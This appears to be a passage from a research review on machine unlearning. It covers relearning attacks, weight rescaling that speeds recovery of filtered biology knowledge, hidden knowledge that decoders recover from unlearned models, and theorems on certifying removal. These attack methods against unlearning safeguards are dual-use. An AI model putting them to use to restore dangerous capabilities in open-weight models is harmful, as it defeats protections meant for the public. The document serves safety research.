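After gradient ascent, the pattern for the clause still pointed in almost exactly the same direction, though the network no longer used it. Relearning the erased clause by training on it is weak evidence that it remained in the weights, because even the distilled network learned it in 17 epochs. Recovering it by training on other clauses is much stronger evidence, since those examples contain nothing about the erased one. Recovery was even easier when clauses shared some inputs. In every run with task-vector negation, the erased clause returned, usually after about six epochs.

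Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why fine-tuning brought back erased clauses. It might change the weights at random until a shallow erasure failed, or it might move them back along the path of the erasure. They split each weight change during recovery into a part parallel to the erasure and a part at right angles to it. For task-vector negation, 91% to 100% of the change was parallel on average. A random change would average between about 29% and 42% for clauses of these sizes. This measure doesn't show whether the weights moved backwards or further forwards, but the return of the clause suggests they moved back. The pattern was less consistent after gradient ascent, especially in the weights for clauses that had not been erased.

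The distilled network did not learn the erased clause within 60 epochs, even when it trained on all the clauses together. Kodama and colleagues suggest that it had arranged its weights around the other clauses, leaving little room for another. Recovery can therefore be slow because a network is hard to retrain, as well as because the knowledge is absent. Nobody can yet read the weights of a language model in this way, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

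### Zero information and fast recovery

Proving that the weights contain no information about the target does not guarantee slow recovery, even though such a proof would seem to cover every attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using two measures based on mutual information. The first is how much the weights depend on which harmful examples someone collected. The second is how well anyone could predict the correct answer from the model's internal representation of a question.

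Their main counterexample has one weight. The input $X$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the correct answer is $Y = X$, and the model's output is $aX$. The company releases it with $a = 0$, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. If the weight started at 0 and training never touched it, it is also independent of any harmful dataset. Both measures are zero. On any harmful example the loss is

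$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and its slope at $a = 0$ is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right. The released model knew nothing about the task but was perfectly set up to learn it.

This matters for skills, such as dangerous biology, where the attacker has training material and wants a model that learns from it quickly. It matters less for secrets, such as Marta's date of birth. If the weights and everything else the attacker holds are together independent of that date, then so is anything the attacker computes from them, and no attack can do better than guessing. Deeb and Roger's ideal of zero mutual information therefore remains a sufficient standard for a fact the attacker does not already have. The counterexample works because a single training example reveals the whole rule.

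Recovery time can also differ between models whose weights hold the same information. In the one-weight model from earlier, which moves halfway towards each example, suppose the harmful example is −1 or +1 and the safe examples are all 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at −0.5 or +0.5. If three safe examples follow it, the weight ends at −0.0625 or +0.0625. In both cases, the sign reveals exactly what the harmful example was. But fine-tuning on that example until the loss, $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, falls to 0.01 takes two steps in the first case and three in the second. An attacker who reads the sign needs no fine-tuning steps, which is a good reason to include more than fine-tuning in the class of attacks.

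### Rescaling the weights before an attack

Rosati and colleagues' other result concerns models that compute exactly the same function with different weights. A model with output $qkx$ behaves identically whether $q$ and $k$ are both 1 or are 8 and 1/8. For a small gradient step, though, the change in $qk$ is proportional to $q^2 + k^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 64 in the second, so the second model learns about 32 times faster at the same learning rate.

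Language models contain pairs of matrices, called queries and keys, that affect the output only through their product. Anyone with the weights can multiply one matrix by a number and divide the other by the same number, in a single pass and without any data. This rescaling does not change the information measures, so a guarantee based on them must hold for the rescaled version that relearns fastest, even if the released version relearns slowly.

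To test this on real models, Rosati and colleagues used *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which showed that removing knowledge before training works better than suppressing it afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents likely to concern dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

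Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 biology questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds, and scored them on those questions and on 100 others.

| Model | Rescaling factor | Median steps to 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
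| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the weights sped up learning in the filtered model until it matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, and slowed learning in the unfiltered model until it looked more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported by O'Brien and colleagues is an artefact of how the weights were scaled.

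That claim goes further than the experiment supports. If removal is defined by the fastest attack, the attacker can pick the best rescaling for each model, but nobody ran the unfiltered model with a rescaling chosen to speed up the attack. On questions that test knowledge beyond the training examples, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind, although with 100 questions and three runs that gap could be due to chance. The attack was also far shorter than the original one and used different material. The experiment does show convincingly that a comparison at one scaling and one learning rate is unreliable.

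An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, supports the same point about unlearning. Rosati and colleagues trained it to sort news articles by topic, then scrubbed its ability to tell two of the topics apart. The scrubbed model took 252 steps on average to relearn the distinction, while a copy that had never learned the task took 75. By the ratio of relearning times, scrubbing therefore appeared to work better than never having learned the task, though the copy was not an ideal comparison because it had not learned the other topics either. But for one scrubbed model, rescaling cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25 without changing any of its outputs.

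The learning rate can create the same illusion. In another test, dividing the weights of one frozen layer by 50 raised the median recovery time from 1 step to 306. An attacker could restore the original speed by multiplying the learning rate by 2,500.

Rosati and colleagues present their theorem as a limit on certificates, and accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. A guarantee would require a bound on how much progress any allowed attack can make at each step, which they do not have.

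### Judging a model by its outputs

Because the final weights cannot certify unlearning, some researchers propose guarantees on the model's outputs instead. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that people care about what a model produces, and that a company should give statistical guarantees about it. Their definition uses two numbers, α and β, and a grader that marks each answer acceptable or not. On ordinary questions, the model must give an acceptable answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. On questions from the region to be forgotten, it must fail to give an acceptable answer with probability at least β.

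For Marta, the grader could mark an answer acceptable if it is correct. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model would have to answer at least 95% of ordinary questions correctly and at most 1% of the questions about her. If an auditor drew 299 questions about her at random and the model answered none correctly, the auditor could be 95% confident that the model's true rate of correct answers about her was below 1%. The auditor would not need a retrained model or a training record, which could be forged.

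Alkhatib and colleagues make three objections to the usual goal of matching a retrained model. One repeats the forgeability argument, and another is that models with nearby weights can behave very differently. In five image classifiers, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights changed the weights by less than 2% overall but lowered accuracy by 12 to 82 percentage points.

This second objection works against definitions based on the distance between weights, but not against (ε, δ)-certified unlearning, which also limits how much more often an unlearned model can state Marta's date of birth than a retrained model can.

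The remaining objection is that a retrained model can itself misbehave. Alkhatib and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. The data contain no copyrighted pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob, yet the generator draws him recognisably when asked, with his yellow skin, two front teeth and tie. The character's owner still has a complaint, but there are no copyrighted pictures to delete. The researchers think the model probably generalised from licensed photographs that show some of his features. If so, this case resembles that of Marta's phone number, and a broader forget set might have removed SpongeBob.

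Bogen and colleagues had used the same generator to make this point with Mickey Mouse, whom it had apparently learned from people's holiday photographs. They conclude that unlearning research has mixed up two goals, neither of which guarantees the other. *Targeted removal* takes chosen data out of training, by retraining or an equivalent procedure. *Output suppression* makes certain outputs less likely, by changing the model or putting a filter around it.

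Their "removal" is close to what earlier sections called non-use, so it does not guarantee low recoverability either. Their "suppression" is broader than suppression in the rest of this report, because it includes filters that leave the weights unchanged. Such a filter may even need the unwanted knowledge, since a system has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him.

The appropriate goal depends on the complaint. If a law requires a company to stop using someone's data, Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not comply. In other cases, suppression might be enough. For example, in 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

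### When the weights are public

Output control protects Marta only while the company controls the outputs. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, fine-tune it, or read its internal activations, and the company cannot recall the copies. The guarantee covered only questions like those in the auditor's sample, asked of the model as the company deployed it.

Even without fine-tuning, people can ask questions that the sample missed. Alkhatib and colleagues themselves give the example of a language model, released by Microsoft researchers, that was supposed to have forgotten the *Harry Potter* books. Asked about a magical sport on broomsticks, with no mention of the series, it answered "Quaffle", the name of a ball in that sport, and attributed the game to Terry Pratchett. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that people who deliberately probe a model can break the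 statistical assumptions. They propose methods that tolerate some change in the questions but do not cover changes to the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well two safeguards survive changes to the weights. They compared their filtered models with models treated by *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous text. The two safeguards performed about equally well on ordinary prompts. But when both kinds of model were fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models stayed as they were. Someone adapting a public model for an innocent purpose could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiment does not bear on this result, because it used fine-tuning on biology questions.

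Alkhatib and colleagues concede much of this, calling protection against reconstructing data from the weights a necessary complement to output control. Their disagreement with other researchers is therefore smaller than it appears from their title. If the model stays on the company's own servers and nobody steals the weights, a well-tested filter may give Marta most of what she wants.

Even low recoverability does not stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions with passages that contained the answers, and the models did well. Circuit-broken models mostly failed to use the passages, but no safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with the passages. A chatbot with a search tool could likewise find the archived directory and read out Marta's phone number, even if no attack could recover the number from the weights.

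## Whether unverifiability shows that gradient-based unlearning only suppresses

An auditor who holds only the final weights cannot certify that Marta's page played no part in producing them. It is tempting to go further and conclude that unlearning by gradient steps never really removes anything. Written out, the argument is:

1. Training can reach the same final weights with or without the forget set.
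2. Therefore no test of the final weights can certify that a company removed the forget set.
3. Gradient-based unlearning starts from weights that contain the knowledge and delivers only new weights.
4. Therefore gradient-based unlearning only suppresses the knowledge.

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth also needs the premise that if nobody can certify removal from a set of weights, the knowledge is still in them. But a lack of proof that knowledge was removed doesn't prove that it remains. The argument also changes the meaning of "removal", which is about non-use in step 2 and about recoverability in step 4.

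### Retraining is just as hard to certify

Suppose the company throws away its model, deletes Marta's page and trains a new model from random weights. If her date of birth appeared nowhere else, the new weights are independent of it, and no attack on them can do better than guessing. But if a dataset that includes her page could have produced the same weights, the auditor can't certify this model either. The missing premise would then imply that the new model contains a date that was never in its training data, so the premise is false.

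Restricting the premise to models that once held the knowledge would exclude the retrained model, but the argument would then depend on the model unlearning starts from, and unverifiability would add nothing to it. The important question is how much knowledge the gradient steps leave behind, which an auditor can investigate without knowing the model's history.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In 100 of these networks, a feature B shared an axis with another feature, A. They trained the networks to stop reporting B while keeping the compression step fixed. The output for B then scored 0.505 at telling inputs with B from inputs without it, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Restoring the old value of a single number, the output's bias, raised the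 score to 0.815. The signal for B was still there, but below the level at which the output responded. The old bias came from a saved copy, but an attacker without one could try different values.

Another intervention only looked like recovery. Taking the absolute value of the hidden signal made the output for B much larger, but the output was even larger when only A was present. An auditor therefore also has to test a recovery attack on inputs that lack the target.

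Thudi et al. and Wang et al. use forgeability to argue for auditing the procedure, and Alkhatib et al. use it to argue for judging outputs. Xue et al. treat it as a security weakness that matters when the auditor can't trust the provider. Dixit et al. call forging "a serious threat to genuine unlearning", which presupposes that genuine unlearning is possible. None of them infers from forgeability that unlearning can only suppress knowledge.

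### Better arguments for inherency

The inherency position has better support than forgeability. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves that, for linear models, gradient ascent on the forget set cannot match retraining for every training history. Radić and colleagues show that the same problem affects any method that receives only the model and the forget set, and that it is common. If a limited number of labelled examples is enough to identify any rule in a class, every learner that minimises its training errors has colliding datasets of the kind they describe, once the datasets are large enough.

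However, these results concern the distance from a retrained model, and the failure they describe is almost the reverse of suppression. A forget-only method fails because the weights contain too little information about the retained data, whereas according to the inherency position they contain too much about the forgotten data. Radić and colleagues point out that a model that stored its whole training set would avoid their impossibility result, because the method could recover the retained data from the weights and retrain. Before that retraining, an attacker could also recover the whole training set, including the data to be forgotten.

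Gradient ascent can also succeed. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single step of the right size can bring a model close to what retraining would give. Their theorems cover linear classifiers and two-layer networks whose training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. In the simplest case, a linear classifier has two training inputs of length 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$, exactly at right angles and both labelled +1. The weights that separate the classes by the widest margin are $w = x_1 + x_2$. With the loss $e^{-w\cdot x}$, an ascent step on $x_2$ with learning rate $e$ gives

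$$w - e\cdot e^{-1}x_2 = x_1$$

Training on $x_1$ alone would give these same weights, so nothing about $x_2$ remains to be recovered. Marta's page and the newsletter overlap, so they would not meet the theorem's assumptions. But the example still refutes the claim that gradient steps can never remove anything.

A second argument for inherency is that no loss function measures removal directly. Most unlearning objectives measure outputs, so a model can score equally well by losing knowledge or by hiding it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how hiding can work. Suppose a model's last hidden state consists of two numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and it scores two possible answers as $r_1 + r_2$ and $-r_1 + r_2$. The output probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, $2r_1$, so $r_2$ has no effect on them. If only $r_2$ encodes the correct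 answer, someone can recover it from the hidden state but not from the outputs.

Their theorem extends this to any direction that changes all the scores by nearly the same amount. It assumes that the hidden state contains random noise independent of the question, whereas an ordinary model computes that state from the question alone. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how hiding is possible than for measuring how much is hidden in a real model.

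To look for hidden knowledge directly, they trained a new decoder for each layer of an unlearned model on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder attached to one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had looked robust when earlier researchers tested it with simple linear classifiers, but decoders that could write free text recovered much more. The experiments did not include a retrained model, so some of the recovered answers may have come from retained data or from what the decoders learned in training.

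*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) scored existing algorithms on forgetting, resistance to recovery and preservation of other abilities, and none came close to the ideal on all three. RMU kept 99.2% of the model's usefulness but did not effectively remove the target knowledge. The pattern held across model families and sizes, which makes it plausible that current methods inherently only suppress knowledge, but an untried objective might still remove it.

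### Training against recovery attacks

If objectives reward hiding because they measure only outputs, researchers can make them measure recovery instead. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with a method called PARS, which minimises

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\,L_{\text{probe}}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

Here $P$ is a set of layers, $\phi^*(\theta)$ denotes the best decoders for those layers, and $L_{\text{probe}}$ is their total error on the forget set. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to make even these decoders fail.

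PARS helped modestly. After a relearning attack on a news benchmark, it scored 26.8 for verbatim recall and 45.3 for factual knowledge, while the next best scores were 39.5 and 49.5. The paper reports reductions of 61% and 19% relative to a method called SAM, but the scores in its table imply about 35% and 10%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO had the same score after relearning.

Training this way could still leave knowledge in the model that one kind of decoder can't detect, so the final test should use attacks that were not used in training. Sondej and colleagues tried an attacker who knew how their method worked and confined each update to the directions that the method had edited. This attacker recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did in every setting. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes the time needed for relearning part of the objective. Training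 could also satisfy that objective without removing anything, because Rosati and colleagues' rescaling can slow relearning while leaving the knowledge in place. The score would have to come from the fastest attack, counting those that rescale the weights first.

The outcome also depends on which parts of the network can change, not just on the objective. When Samanta and colleagues let the compression step change as fast as the rest of the network, B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.501. In comparison runs with the same loss function and starting networks but a fixed compression step, restoring the bias gave 0.820. Removal was still incomplete when the compression step could change, because more flexible classifiers could detect traces of B.

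Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between methods in image classifiers. They let an attacker move the weights a limited distance to restore recognition of a forgotten class. After gradient ascent, recognition returned almost to its original level. After ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, which is also gradient-based, the attack did about as well as on a retrained model. Fine-tuning was much less reliable when the task was to forget only some of the images in a class.

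### What an inherency theorem would have to state

To prove that gradient-based unlearning only suppresses, one would need a lower bound on what an attacker can recover. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a class of objectives, $\Theta_0$ a set of starting models that contain the knowledge, and $T$ the largest number of gradient steps allowed. Write $U_{L,t}(\theta_0)$ for the weights after $t$ steps on objective $L$, and $\theta_R$ for a retrained model. With recoverability defined as before, for attacks $\mathcal{A}$ and a budget $B$, the theorem would state that there is some $c > 0$ such that

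$$\mathrm{Rec}\big(U_{L,t}(\theta_0);\mathcal{A},B\big) \ge \mathrm{Rec}(\theta_R;\mathcal{A},B) + c$$

for every $L$ in $\mathcal{L}$, every $\theta_0$ in $\Theta_0$ and every $t \le T$ at which the model still performs well on retained material.

Without limits on the objectives, this is false. The objective $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_R\rVert^2$ has gradient $\theta-\theta_R$, so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives exactly the retrained weights. No company would use this objective, since it would have to retrain first, but the inherency position covers "whatever objective". The theorem also has to require good performance on retained material. Otherwise, the objective $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ would be a counterexample, since minimizing it sets every weight to zero and removes all knowledge.

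The limit on steps is needed because a company with enough computing power could wipe the weights and train again. Lee and colleagues tested a method, UNDO, that lies between editing and retraining. It first suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then mixes the resulting weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

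Finally, UNDO trains the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. When α is 0, the weights don't change, and when α is 1, only noise is left. On small language and arithmetic tasks, models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took. The company can get more resistance by using more computation, so a theorem that gradient-based unlearning only suppresses knowledge would have to state the amount of computation below which it holds.

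Certified unlearning is a more serious problem for the theorem. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) gives an (ε, δ) guarantee for editing a trained network. Its approach, now known as noisy fine-tuning, combines gradient steps on the retained data with clipping and random noise. An attack is only further computation on the weights, so the guarantee covers every attack. If an attack finds a fact in a retrained model with probability $p$, it finds the fact in the edited model with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$. For Marta's date of birth, which has about 29,000 possible values, this bound is less than 1 in 10,000 when ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.00005, however much computation the attacker uses. A theorem with a larger $c$ therefore can't cover noisy fine-tuning at these settings, unless the noise ruins the model or the method needs more steps than $T$ allows.

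*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) examines a guarantee that $t$ steps of noisy fine-tuning give nearly indistinguishable results from any two starting models, including one with random weights. If $t$ steps produce an accurate model from the trained weights, they must also produce one from random weights, which amounts to training from scratch in $t$ steps. Unlearning with this guarantee therefore can't both preserve good accuracy and take fewer steps than the fastest possible retraining. But the paper considers the guarantee unnecessarily strong, because certified unlearning needs to cover only the trained and retrained models, which are usually much closer together than two arbitrary starting points.

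Several recent results come closer to the inherency theorem in one respect or another. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) covers every unlearning method for diffusion models, which generate images. If ε measures how much of an unwanted concept survives, γ the damage to neighbouring concepts, κ how entangled the concepts are, and $L$ is a constant, then

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

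If $\kappa/L$ is 0.2, complete erasure (ε = 0) damages the neighbours by at least 0.2. The bound sets a minimum for this damage, but it doesn't rule out erasure.

The paper on relearning delay proves that, for strongly convex and smooth losses, gradient descent relearns the data within a bounded delay from any unlearned weights. The proof doesn't depend on how the company reached those weights, so it covers every unlearning objective and also applies to a model that never saw the data. It therefore can't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

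Zhang and colleagues prove upper limits on how much an attack can recover if it shifts the weights by at most a distance η and random noise of size σ is then added. To limit an attacked model's score with 90% probability when η = σ, the auditor adds noise to many copies of the unlearned model and takes the 98.9th percentile of their scores. When η = 3σ, the auditor needs the 99.999th percentile, which requires on the order of 100,000 copies. Showing that suppression is inherent to gradient-based unlearning would require a minimum recovery for all models, but this result gives a maximum for one particular model.

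| Result | Methods or objectives | Starting models | Update budget | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherency theorem (needed) | Every objective in a stated class | Every model that has the knowledge | Every run up to $T$ steps that keeps the model useful | More is recoverable than after retraining |
| *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence* | Gradient ascent on the forget set | Linear models trained in two orders | Long enough runs | At least one model misses the retrained target |
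| Radić and colleagues | Any method given only the model and forget set | Models with colliding datasets | Unlimited | A minimum distance from retraining |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | None specified | Models with a direction that outputs ignore | None | Hidden states can hold what outputs conceal |
| *You Can't Have It Both Ways* | Any method | Diffusion models with entangled concepts | Unlimited | Erasure damages neighbouring concepts |
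| *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* | Any | Any weights, with a strongly convex loss | Unlimited | Relearning time has an upper limit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any | One model at a time | Not relevant | Bounds on recovery after small weight changes |

None of the proved results has the conclusion in the first row. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) also suggests that a claim about every starting model would be hard to defend. It derives conditions under which forgetting updates stay trapped near the original solution or escape from it, and finds that stronger memorisation can make escape easier. The outcome therefore depends on the model and its data, although escaping isn't the same as losing the knowledge. Stating the budget as a distance moved instead of a number of steps would not help, because *Distance Is Not Enough* found that which weights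 move also matters.

A narrower claim could still be true, namely that short unlearning runs without added noise, on objectives that measure only outputs, inherently leave recoverable knowledge in large language models. The experiments fit this claim well, but no one has proved it, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the mechanism behind the vulnerability as "poorly understood".

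### When the procedure and the attack disagree

On the rival reading, forgeability shows only that "removal" must be defined by the procedure or by what attacks can recover. This reading fits the theorems better, but the two kinds of definition can disagree about the same model. If two companies have identical weights but only one trained on Marta's page, a procedural definition passes one and fails the other. Recoverability is the same for both, so any definition based only on the weights must disagree with the procedural one about one of the companies, however good the attacks become.

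Alkhatib and colleagues report a disagreement of this sort in an image classifier. Retraining without certain images lowered accuracy on them from 84.06% to 33.07%. They then used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels large enough to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. The set missed the right label at a rate of 0.06 for the original model and 0.08 for the retrained one. Retraining had removed the images by the procedural standard but hardly changed the result of this output test. The test is harsh because a model can include the right label by returning a long list.

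They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is guaranteed not to reveal private information about that person to one that never trained on the data but might reveal such information. They leave compliance with data-protection law, which mainly concerns how companies process data, to a separate line of research.

A definition that combines the two approaches has the same conflict. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) requires that no computationally efficient adversary be able to tell the unlearned model from one trained without the forget set. This ignores differences that no realistic attacker could detect, but it still uses retraining as the standard. A company that erased Marta's phone number completely would therefore fail, because an adversary could identify its model by the missing number.

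The evidence for the two verdicts also holds up differently over time. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test for an auditor who can run the company's training and unlearning algorithms and knows the initial model and the order of the data. The test produces a lower bound on ε, and if that bound exceeds the ε the company promised, the promise is false at a stated level of confidence. A low bound doesn't prove the promise true. Still, whether the company used Marta's page is a fixed fact about the past, while a better attack could later overturn a verdict that her date of birth is unrecoverable within a given budget.
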